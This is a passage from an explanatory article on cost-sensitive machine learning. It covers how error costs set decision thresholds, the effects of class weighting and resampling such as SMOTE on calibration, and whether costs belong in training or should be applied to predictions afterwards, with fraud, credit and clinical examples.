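| Refuse | $20 | −$20 |
| Approve | −x | 0.02x |

Refusing a legitimate payment annoys a customer, while refusing a fraudulent one may prevent further fraud. Reversing the signs and applying the formula gives

p* = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 40%, a $100 payment at 15% and a $1,000 payment at 3.8%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the bank's 2% commission also grows with the amount.

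Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* applies this approach to two days of real card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. It assumes a 2% commission, a cost of €10 for refusing a legitimate payment, and a loss of the full amount plus €20 for approving a fraudulent one. The table gives the profit on the half of the transactions that the model did not train on.

| Policy | Profit |
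|---|---|
| Approve everything | €216,525 |
| Threshold of 50% | €235,235 |
| Single threshold of 3%, tuned on the training data | €238,123 |
| Threshold that varies with the amount | €237,032 |
| The same, with recalibrated probabilities | €238,588 |
| Perfect foresight | €251,032 |

The varying threshold beat the single tuned one only after recalibration, and then by just €465. The 246 frauds in the test data would have cost about €140 each, so three or four of them could account for the difference. The model gave most payments a very low probability of fraud, so the choice between these thresholds probably affected few decisions.

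The costs in such tables are uncertain. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* notes that a missed fraud can lead to further fraud on the same card and damage the company's reputation, and that blocking a legitimate payment wastes investigators' time.

Unlike a bank deciding whether to approve a payment, a charity deciding whether to send someone a letter doesn't know the amount at stake. In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Zadrozny and Elkan therefore estimate both the probability of a gift and its size for each person. If a letter costs $1, the charity should write to someone with a 5% chance of giving $30, whose expected gift is $1.50, but not to someone with a 10% chance of giving $5, whose expected gift is $0.50. Using the same average gift for everyone would wrongly rank the second person above the first.

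### More than two classes

With k classes, the matrix has k² entries. Setting the cost of correct predictions to zero leaves up to k(k − 1) error costs, or 6 for three classes, 90 for ten and 999,000 for an image classifier with 1,000 labels. A single threshold is no longer enough, so the system has to calculate the expected cost of every possible prediction.

Suppose a patient with chest pain has an 80% chance of heartburn, a 15% chance of angina and a 5% chance of a heart attack. The costs below are invented for illustration.

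| Prediction | If heartburn | If angina | If heart attack | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 0 | 10 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Angina | 2 | 0 | 30 | 3.1 |
| Heart attack | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.6 |

Treating the patient for angina has the lowest expected cost, although heartburn is much more likely and a heart attack would be much more serious. The treatment does little harm if the patient only has heartburn, and it avoids most of the harm of sending a heart attack patient home.

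### How MetaCost makes other learners follow the matrix

Some learning programs output only a label, and many others apply a 50% threshold to their own probabilities. Engineers can adapt such a program to the error costs by changing the proportions of the classes in its training data, and Elkan derived a formula for this change. Domingos's MetaCost changes the training labels instead and works with any number of classes.

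MetaCost averages the predictions of several models and relabels each training example with the class that has the lowest expected cost. If missing an illness costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, every patient with an estimated risk of at least 1% is labeled "ill". A patient who was ill is relabeled "healthy" if the estimated risk was only 0.4%. The new labels record the lowest-cost decisions, so a final classifier that learns to reproduce them will follow the cost matrix, but any probabilities it reports are not estimates of the risk of illness.

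An engineer could skip the relabelling and apply the rule directly to the averaged predictions for each new case. The University of Waikato's *Metacost*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, says this should give similar results. The advantage of MetaCost is that it produces a single classifier, which runs faster and which a person can read if it is something like a small decision tree.

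In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling compared MetaCost with their own method on 12 datasets, using decision trees. Their method tries different thresholds on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the one with the lowest cost. When they set the costs according to class sizes, their method did better than MetaCost on nine datasets, worse on two and about equally well on one. With cost ratios from 2:1 to 20:1, it did better on six and worse on three. They suggest that MetaCost may overfit, meaning that it learns accidental features of the training data, because it uses the same kind of learner to relabel the examples and to build the final model.

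MetaCost also ties the final classifier to one cost matrix. If the clinic decides that a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times, it has to relabel its examples and train the classifier again.

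## What do class weights and resampling decide about errors?

Engineers change the class proportions in their training data either to make a learning algorithm account for a cost matrix or because they worry that one class is too rare for the algorithm to learn. These reasons are easy to confuse. In either case, the change shifts the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but engineers who are only worried about rarity have usually not compared the harm of the two errors.

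### Why researchers worry about rare classes

An influential example is the mammogram dataset used in *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002). It has 10,923 normal examples and 260 abnormal ones, so a program that always answers "normal" is right 97.7% of the time. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, note that a decision tree reached only about 97% accuracy on these data. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, always giving the more common answer produced higher accuracy than trying to tell the cases apart.

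Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that the problem is the use of accuracy as a measure and 50% as the threshold. They simulated diseases that affect 1% of patients and fitted logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of a patient's measurements into a probability. At a 50% threshold, the typical model detected no cases. Lowering the threshold fixed this without changing the model.

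Rarity can also impair learning. Many decision tree programs grow a large tree and then prune the branches that don't seem to improve it. Elkan warns that when all classes but one are rare, the program C4.5 often prunes away every branch and gives everyone the same answer, so no threshold can separate ill patients from healthy ones.

### How the usual remedies work

The simplest remedy is to weight each class in inverse proportion to its size. The "balanced" option in scikit-learn sets each class's weight to the total number of examples divided by the product of the number of classes and the size of that class. With the screening clinic's 10 ill and 990 healthy people, each ill person gets a weight of 50 and each healthy person about 0.5, a ratio of 99 to 1.

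Random undersampling reaches the same balance by discarding the records of 980 healthy people. Random oversampling copies randomly chosen records of ill people until there are 990. Chawla and colleagues thought copying worked poorly for decision trees because a tree can draw a tiny region around each repeated example, which does little to help it classify new patients.

Their alternative, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), invents new examples. It takes an example x of the rare class, finds its nearest neighbours in that class (usually five) and picks one of them, y, at random. It then creates

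x_new = x + λ(y − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose one ill patient is 50 years old with a blood value of 4.0, and an ill neighbour is 60 with a value of 6.0. If λ is 0.3, SMOTE adds a synthetic ill patient aged 53 with a value of 4.6. These synthetic patients fill the gaps between real cases, so a decision tree tends to draw larger regions for the rare class. But some of them might have combinations of laboratory results that are impossible in a real person.

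SMOTE became extremely popular. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works citing the original paper by November 2026, half of them outside computer science.

### The rebalancing theorem

Elkan worked out how to change the class proportions so that a program with one threshold behaves as if it had another. Let p0 be the threshold the program uses, and p* the threshold that the error costs require. The engineer should multiply the number of negative examples by

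m = [p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p0)/p0].

The formula is easiest to derive from odds. Among patients with similar records, the odds of illness are the number of ill people divided by the number of healthy ones, or p/(1 − p). Multiplying the number of healthy people by m divides these odds by m. A patient whose real risk is p* should land exactly on the program's threshold, so

p0/(1 − p0) = [p*/(1 − p*)] / m,

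and solving for m gives the theorem. The engineer can apply m as a weight on the healthy examples or as the share of them to keep.

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold, p*, is 1/21, or 4.8%. For a program that uses a 50% threshold, the multiplier m is 1/20, so the clinic should train on all ten ill people and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones, a ratio of about 1 to 5 rather than an even balance. The formula for m doesn't include the base rate, so the right proportions in the new training set depend on how common the disease was in the old one.

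Elkan also doubted that rebalancing improves the models that standard learning programs produce. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class sizes alters only its estimate of the base rate. Class proportions have little effect on the splits in a decision tree, although they do affect pruning. Elkan therefore recommended training on the original data and applying the costs to the estimated probabilities.

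### The cost ratio inside balanced weights

The theorem can also be used in reverse to find the costs an engineer implicitly accepts by balancing the classes. At a 1% base rate, balancing multiplies the number or total weight of healthy examples by 1/99. With a 50% threshold, the program then flags everyone whose real risk is above 1%, which is the best policy if a missed case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. In general, balancing at a base rate of b sets the threshold on real risk to b and the cost ratio to (1 − b)/b.

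The table compares this ratio with rough estimates of the actual costs. The ovarian figures use the base rate in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' training data.

| Data | Base rate | Ratio implied by balancing | Ratio from estimated costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 30% | 2.3:1 | 5:1 |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | 4.2:1 | 16:1 |
| Card payments | 0.17% | about 590:1 | about 12:1 |

The credit estimate comes from the dataset's own cost matrix, and the ovarian estimate comes from the outcomes that Wynants and colleagues assumed. The card estimate compares an average loss of about €140 on a missed fraud with about €12 for refusing a legitimate payment. If these figures are right, balancing the classes would make a bank too willing to lend and much too willing to block card payments.

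The implied ratio can also change while the harm stays the same. For the same disease, the screening clinic gets a ratio of 99:1, but a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill would get 4:1. If the screening clinic added records of another 9,000 healthy people, its ratio would rise to 999:1.

Testing with balanced accuracy may not reveal the problem, because that metric has the same cost ratio built in. An engineer who balances the training data and then measures balanced accuracy will probably conclude that balancing worked. The weight alone may not show why it was chosen, either. Autor and colleagues note that a 99-to-1 weight on pneumonia could reflect the danger of missing it, its rarity in the data, or both.

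Engineers can also count the same concern twice. Suppose the screening clinic balances its data and then lowers the threshold to 1% because missed cases are serious. Each step multiplies the cost ratio by 99, so the clinic treats a missed case as 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. It would flag anyone with a real risk above about 0.01%.

### Restoring the probabilities

Balanced training also makes the model's probabilities too high for the real population. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them. If a model trained at base rate b reports a probability p, and the true base rate is b′, the corrected probability is

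p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

If a model is trained on a balanced set but the true base rate is 1%, a reported probability of 50% falls to 1% when corrected for the true base rate, 90% falls to 8.3%, and 99% falls to 50%. A doctor who used the uncorrected 90% would overstate the patient's risk almost elevenfold.

The formula assumes that the class sizes have changed but the mix of patients within each class has not. Class weights and random resampling roughly preserve that mix. SMOTE adds synthetic patients who differ from the real ones, which makes the correction less reliable.

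*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction for predictions from artificially balanced data. Without it, the predictions were very poorly calibrated in the paper's simulations and in an example from the International Stroke Trial.

Another option is to estimate the correction from data with the original class proportions. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues add a constant to the logarithm of the odds, chosen so that the average prediction matches the observed frequency. Elkan's formula also amounts to adding a constant, which for balanced data and a true base rate b′ is the natural logarithm of b′/(1 − b′), or about −4.6 when b′ is 1%.

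### What happened in clinical prediction models

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested these effects using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on four-fifths of the women, using age, tumour size and the number of papillary structures (small growths inside the tumour). They either left the training data unchanged or balanced it by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested every model on the remaining women.

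Balancing did not help the models tell the tumours apart. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher risk than a randomly chosen woman without it, averaged between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method. But the balanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. Correcting them would have required a constant between −1.3 and −1.5, compared with the −1.4 that Elkan's formula predicts and almost zero for the models trained on the original data.

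Moving the threshold changed the decisions about as much as balancing did. At a 50% threshold, the models trained on the original data detected about 30% of the cancers and gave false alarms for 4% of the women with benign tumours. With the threshold lowered to 19.2%, the base rate in the training data, these models performed similarly to the balanced models at 50%. Both groups detected 69% to 75% of the cancers and gave false alarms for 22% to 26% of the women with benign tumours. However, 19.2% is not necessarily a good threshold, because it reflects the same implicit cost ratio of 4.2 to 1.

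A doctor who chose a threshold from clinical costs would have done badly with the balanced models. At thresholds of 30% or higher, following the models' predictions would have been worse than treating nobody.

The team also ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and base rate, with 2,000 training sets for each. Balancing did not raise the typical AUC in any combination. The typical error in the risk estimates was also close to Elkan's prediction.

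| Base rate | Predicted constant | Typical constant after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Most of the average overestimation therefore follows arithmetically from changing the class sizes, and recalibration almost always removed it. But recalibration with a constant cannot fix predictions that are too spread out, and SMOTE in particular pushed them too close to 0 or 1. Undersampling 2,500 patients with a 1% base rate left about 25 ill people and 25 healthy ones, too few for ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors.

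Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the work to more flexible models in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They tested six learning algorithms, each with four kinds of resampling and with none, in 18 simulated scenarios. On average, no model trained on rebalanced data was better calibrated than the models trained without correction. When 20% of patients had the outcome, most models trained on undersampled data had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for predicting zero risk for everyone.

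Random forests trained on duplicated cases were an exception and often stayed well calibrated in the simulations. This is probably because trees can isolate the repeated examples in tiny regions, where the copies have little influence on predictions for other cases. Chawla and colleagues argued against copying for the same reason. The exception did not hold in a test on 34,098 intensive-care patients, where every rebalanced model overestimated the risk of death.

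Carriero and colleagues did not test whether moving the threshold would have done as well. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, had compared resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix in one application. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, so they offered the same trade-offs between detected cases and false alarms.

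Real clinical data show much the same pattern. For *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) assembled ten datasets covering 605,842 patients and invited the researchers who had built several published models to retrain them on balanced data. The typical AUC fell slightly, by 0.002 to 0.01 depending on the method, and the typical Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The study tested only equal class sizes, so a milder adjustment might have distorted the probabilities less.

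### When rebalancing helps for other reasons

Some algorithms learn better from rebalanced data. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a 2% base rate, a typical training set had 1,797 patients, about 36 of whom had the outcome. Every kind of resampling improved the AUC of random forests and of support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. The same methods worsened XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence. On the intensive-care data, resampling also slightly improved support vector machines, but not random forests.

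Part of SMOTE's early success probably came from the learning programs used to test it. Chawla and colleagues used the decision-tree learner C4.5, the rule learner Ripper and a naive Bayes classifier. In their tests, combining SMOTE with undersampling gave better trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms than undersampling alone, changing the weight Ripper gave each type of error, or changing the base rates in naive Bayes. Intharah and colleagues report that independent studies find smaller gains when researchers use stronger learners and tune the decision threshold.

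Published studies may exaggerate how much newer methods improve on SMOTE. In papers that proposed a variant of SMOTE or a competing method, the new method beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, but mostly the inventors ran these comparisons themselves. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applied studies resample the whole dataset before setting aside test examples. SMOTE can then build a training example from a patient who later appears in the test set, which makes the model look better than it is.

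Rebalancing also helps with optimisation. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples. If 1% of patients are ill, a random batch of 32 contains no ill patient about 72% of the time, so most updates carry no direct information about what illness looks like. Balanced batches give the network a steadier signal. Researchers were adjusting neural networks for rare classes in 1991. Class weights can lose their influence over long training runs, and Autor and colleagues got better results on chest X-rays by applying the weights after training.

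Undersampling also reduces computation, which can make it attractive for very large datasets. Andersen and colleagues found a clear improvement in AUC only when they undersampled a set of 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements, of which fewer than 2% were dangerously low. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, meaning the model ranked patients better overall, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, meaning its probabilities were much less accurate.

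Researchers who want these benefits can rebalance the data, recalibrate the predicted probabilities and then choose a threshold from the error costs. They should also compare the result with a model trained on the original data, because recalibration did not always correct the probabilities in Carriero and colleagues' study. Some medical researchers now avoid rebalancing. *IHIT-BED* (2025) describes a model for detecting bacteria in the blood, which about 6.6% of its training patients had. The researchers did not rebalance the classes because earlier studies had linked such corrections to poor calibration.

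### Sampling in proportion to cost

Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe developed a way to resample training data by cost in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (2003). For each training example, an engineer works out how much more a wrong prediction would cost than a right one, then samples the examples in proportion to that difference. An example that is 20 times as costly to get wrong as another appears 20 times as often, so counting errors in the new sample is equivalent to adding up costs in the original population. A program that minimises the number of errors therefore minimises the total cost.

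To avoid duplicating high-cost examples, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe consider each example once and keep it with a probability equal to its cost divided by the largest possible cost. This can discard most of the data, so they repeat the procedure, train a classifier on each sample and combine the predictions.

Elkan's figures for card payments illustrate the method. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars, rather than refusing it, makes the bank x + 20 dollars worse off. Refusing a legitimate one makes it 0.02x + 20 dollars worse off. If the largest payment is $1,000, the bank would keep these shares of its examples:

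| Payment | Cost of a wrong decision | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, fraudulent | $1,020 | 100% |
| $1,000, legitimate | $40 | 3.9% |
| $100, fraudulent | $120 | 11.8% |
| $100, legitimate | $22 | 2.2% |

A program that learned the resulting probabilities accurately and used a 50% threshold would apply the same thresholds to the real risk as Elkan's cost matrix, such as 3.8% for a $1,000 payment.

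If fraud became twice as common, the new sample would contain about twice as many frauds, and the thresholds would not change. Under balanced weights, the same change would roughly halve the implied cost of missing a fraud.

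## Should error costs be built into training or applied to the predictions afterwards?

Engineers who know their error costs can apply them during training or afterwards. They can build the costs into training through class weights, cost-proportionate sampling or a custom loss function, and then act directly on the trained model's output. Or they can train with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and then use the model's predicted probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

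If a model could learn every patient's true risk, this choice would not matter. Suppose a missed case at the screening clinic is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a model would flag the same people whether it was trained without weights and used with a 1% threshold, or trained with a weight of 99 on ill people and used with a 50% threshold. Real models are imperfect, so the two designs can lead to different decisions.

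The case for applying costs afterwards is largely practical. A clinic that revises its costs only has to move the threshold, two hospitals with different priorities can share one model, and doctors can read the output as a risk. The case for training with costs is that an imperfect model will be wrong about some patients, and these should be patients for whom a mistake does little harm. An ordinary loss contains no information about which patients those are. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, describe the disagreement as longstanding.

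### Which thresholds does an ordinary loss emphasise?

Ordinary training usually minimises a proper loss. Let L(p, y) be the loss for reporting a probability p when the outcome is y, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The loss is proper if, for any true probability q, the expected loss

q × L(p, 1) + (1 − q) × L(p, 0)

is lowest at p = q. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper, but absolute error is not. For a patient with a 30% chance of being ill, the expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so training would push the model to report no risk at all.

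A proper loss may look neutral about error costs, but it is equivalent to a weighted mixture of costs at every possible threshold. Take a clinic with a threshold of c, and scale its costs so that a false alarm costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c. Reporting p leads this clinic to miss an ill patient if p is below c, and to raise a false alarm about a healthy one if p is at least c. Now imagine one such clinic for every threshold between 0 and 1, and give each a weight w(c). Their total weighted cost is

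L(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = p to 1, if the patient is ill

L(p, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to p, if the patient is healthy.

If w(c) is 2 at every threshold, these integrals equal (1 − p)² and p², which is squared error. If w(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), they equal −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which is log loss. Autor and colleagues trace this kind of decomposition to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, Leonard Savage in 1971 and Mark Schervish in 1989. Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen used it in 2005 to choose among proper losses.

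Squared error therefore gives all thresholds equal weight, while log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%. The weights make no difference to a perfect model, because predicting the true probability is best at every threshold, but they influence which mistakes an imperfect model still makes after training. If a model predicts p when the true probability is q, only clinics with thresholds between p and q are led to the wrong decision.

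Suppose half of a population has a 1% risk and the other half a 50% risk, and the clinic must choose between two models that each slightly misestimate one group's risk. The last two rows show how much each error raises the affected group's average loss.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Report for people with a 1% risk | 1% | 0.1% |
| Report for people with a 50% risk | 45% | 50% |
| Extra squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
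| Extra log loss | 0.0050 | 0.0141 |

Squared error selects model B and log loss selects model A. Model A is better for a clinic with a threshold of 0.5%, because model B would clear everyone with a 1% risk, but model B is better for a clinic with a threshold of 47%. So when engineers choose a loss, they affect whose decisions the model serves best, even if they intend only to report probabilities and leave the value judgments to others.

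An engineer with a rough idea of the costs could choose a proper loss that concentrates its weight on plausible thresholds. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen described a family of such losses, the Beta losses, which give each threshold c a weight of c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1). Setting both α and β to 0 gives log loss (cross-entropy), and setting both to 1 gives squared error, apart from a constant factor. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, trained deep neural networks with Beta losses. These networks had lower misclassification costs than networks trained with cross-entropy, and better accuracy, squared error and AUC. Cross-entropy may therefore be a questionable default even for someone with no view about costs.

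### Simple models can gain from costs in training

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that the better design depends on whether the model can express the true probabilities. If it can, ordinary training will find them given enough data, and moving the threshold then produces the lowest-cost decisions for any cost ratio. If it cannot, the model is misspecified, and its best version can change with the cost ratio, so moving the threshold may not be enough.

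In their example, two classes of cases form overlapping oval clouds on a graph, one wider and the other taller. The ideal boundary between them is therefore curved, but the model can only draw a straight line. Ordinary training finds a line with a slope of one, and changing the threshold moves this line without changing its slope. But the slope of the lowest-cost line depends on the relative costs of the two kinds of error. The best lines at the two extremes, where one kind of error costs 99 times as much as the other, are at right angles to each other.

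Dmochowski and colleagues also proved that weighted log loss is an upper bound on a smoothed version of the total cost, so making the loss small also keeps the cost small. They concluded from this and from tests on real data that weighted training is generally better.

Finocchiaro and colleagues constructed a more surprising case, in which the ideal boundary is a straight line, so a linear model could make the best possible decisions. But ordinary training chooses the line that best fits the probabilities. That line has the wrong slope for the decision, and changing the threshold cannot correct it. Weighted cross-entropy is not guaranteed to find the right line either. Under the paper's assumptions, the right line can be found with a weighted hinge loss, which penalises only cases on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

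They then trained linear models on samples of 500 cases and repeated each experiment 100 times. On the German credit data, with the published cost matrix, the average cost per applicant was 0.80 after ordinary training and 0.69 after a search for a better threshold. Training with either weighted cross-entropy or a loss built from the cost matrix reduced it to 0.63. Refusing everyone would have given an average cost of about 0.70, so even after the threshold search the ordinary model was barely better than that. Weighted cross-entropy reduced the cost even though it lowered accuracy from 69% to 50%.

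On two datasets with three classes, no method was clearly best, and searching for thresholds slightly raised the average cost. Finocchiaro and colleagues suspect that searches work poorly with several classes. An engineer whose model gives reasonable probabilities would not need a search, because choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost works for any number of classes. These results therefore provide little evidence about that way of applying costs afterwards. The advantage of training with costs shrank when the team replaced the linear models with a four-layer neural network.

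### Flexible models often do well with a threshold alone

The broadest comparison of the two designs comes from Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*. They used nine public datasets on fraud, marketing, customer churn and credit, each with between 7,032 and 590,540 cases and error costs that varied from case to case. They trained logistic regression, a small neural network and gradient boosting (which builds decision trees in sequence) with each of three losses: cross-entropy, cross-entropy weighted by each case's error costs, and the expected cost itself.

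The table shows average savings across the datasets. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than treating every case as positive or every case as negative, whichever costs less. The last column shows the savings when Elkan's formula is used to set a separate threshold for each case.

| Model | Training loss | Threshold of 50% | Threshold for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.36 |
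| | Weighted cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| | Weighted cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| | Expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gradient boosting | Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| | Weighted cross-entropy | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The highest savings came from training the two flexible models with cross-entropy and then setting a threshold for each case. Only logistic regression, the simplest model, gained from including costs in training once the threshold was set correctly, which fits the theory about misspecified models. But savings of 0.41 are only slightly better than 0.39 or 0.40, so using the costs sensibly at either stage achieves nearly the best result. Ignoring them at both stages is much worse, as the first row for each model shows.

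Using costs at both stages can also make results worse. When Vanderschueren and colleagues applied case-by-case thresholds to models trained with weighted cross-entropy, savings for the neural network fell from 0.40 to 0.13. The weights had already inflated the probabilities, so applying low thresholds counted the same costs twice. Recalibrating the probabilities before applying the thresholds brought savings back up to 0.36.

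The thresholds worked especially well when they varied with the amount at stake. For the neural network trained with cross-entropy, savings were 0.35 with a single threshold based on average costs and 0.41 with separate thresholds. An engineer who trains with ordinary cross-entropy can vary the threshold this way without changing the model.

### When weights weaken what a network learns

Autor and colleagues found larger advantages in applying costs afterwards. They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding, and two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a 121-layer neural network on the X-rays and adapted a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, for the photographs.

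In most experiments, the team treated one class, such as pneumonia, as 99 times as important as any other. They either put this weight into the training loss or trained without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards. The adjustment multiplies the predicted probability of each class by its weight and rescales the results to add up to one. They ran each version five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which weighted training tries to minimise. They also calculated a weighted score for correct classifications, where higher is better.

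| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Score, weighted training | Score, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rarer classes (balanced weights) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
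| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting the predictions after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons. Its worst run also beat the best run of weighted training in every comparison except infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). For pneumonia, its average loss was 7% lower. The two methods differed less in their actual classifications, where they tied for an enlarged heart and for infiltration and were almost equal for cats.

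The costs still had to be applied, either in training or afterwards. For pneumonia, the team also tested the unweighted network without any adjustment, and it did significantly worse on both measures than the network trained with weights. A hospital that dropped its weights because of these results but kept the default decision rule would miss more of the cases it cares about.

Autor and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two effects of a loss. It guides how the network turns what it has learned into a prediction, which they call choosing, and it determines how much the network gains by learning to tell images apart. A weight of 99 guides choosing correctly but can reduce the gain from learning.

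As a two-class example, suppose a network has identified a group of patients with a 30% risk of pneumonia, and could learn to divide it into equal halves with risks of 10% and 50%. With ordinary log loss, this would lower the average loss in the group by 0.102. With 99:1 weights, scaled to average one, the best prediction for the whole group is already 98%. Dividing the group would change it only to 92% for the lower-risk half and 99% for the higher-risk half, lowering the average loss by just 0.008. Training adjusts the network in proportion to such gains, so the weighted loss pushes it much less toward features that separate the two halves.

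With 99:1 costs, the clinic should flag everyone with a risk above 1%, so separating 10% from 50% would not change any decision. In the mixture of thresholds, these weights leave the emphasis at 1% unchanged and remove about 96% of it at 50%. This reduction could still harm performance near the 1% threshold, because a network may learn to recognise doubtful cases partly by learning what distinguishes clearer ones. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights increase the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training might therefore work well where early learning is very easy.

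Noise could also explain part of the gap. Only about 200 of the training X-rays, roughly 0.3%, showed pneumonia. When each of these counts 99 times as much as another image, their accidental features can strongly influence training. The team considered a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, but objected that the unweighted network should then win even without adjustment. That objection is not decisive, because the weighted loss penalises the ordinary risks that an unadjusted network outputs, however precise they are.

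The results may not carry over to milder weights or to other settings. The team followed standard training settings and changed only the loss, so settings tuned for weighted training might narrow the gap. In earlier two-class work on pneumonia, three of the four researchers had found effects that were statistically significant but small in practice. They suggest that the harm from weighting grows with the problem's complexity. This would help reconcile their findings with those of Vanderschueren and colleagues, who studied two-class problems and found small differences between well-designed systems.

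### Why weights can fade in deep networks

Weights can also fail when a large network is trained for a long time. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed the decisions of deep networks early in training but had less effect as training continued.

A large network can often classify every training example correctly. Once it does so with high confidence, the loss on each example is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 99 barely moves the boundary between classes. Earlier theoretical work showed that when a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, a simple model trained for long enough approaches the same boundary whatever the cost weights. A small model cannot fit every example, so it keeps making errors, and the cost weights still determine which ones.

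Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large numbers in the model, and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. They were uneasy about relying on such methods because an engineer who wants a cost ratio of 20:1 has no obvious way to work out how much regularisation to use.

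Applying the costs afterwards avoids this problem, but a network that has fitted every training example may also be overconfident about new ones. If it predicts a 0.1% risk for patients whose real risk is 3%, a threshold of 1% will wrongly clear them. Engineers therefore need to check the network's calibration on fresh data, particularly near the thresholds they plan to use.

### One predictor for many losses

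Moving the threshold of a simple model can fail, but training a separate model for each user's error costs takes a lot of computation. Omniprediction, which Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues introduced in *Omnipredictors* (2022), is an attempt to avoid both problems. An omnipredictor is a single model whose predictions users with different losses can each turn into good decisions without retraining it.

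Its guarantee is relative to a set of simpler rules, H, such as all linear rules. For every loss ℓ in a chosen family, a predictor p must satisfy

expected ℓ(best action given p(x), y) ≤ lowest expected ℓ(h(x), y) for any h in H, plus a small error ε.

The left side is the cost to a user who treats the predicted probability as correct and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The right side is the cost of the best rule in H for that user's own loss. If the clinic uses a cost ratio of 99:1 and a specialist hospital uses 4:1, each should do about as well with the shared predictor as with the best linear rule for its own costs.

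This is consistent with the example in which no threshold could turn a straight line, because an omnipredictor does not have to belong to H. Designers usually make it more complex than the rules in H and train it to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. This requirement, called multicalibration, prevents the predictor from overstating the risk for one group and understating it for another in ways that would let a rule in H achieve a lower loss.

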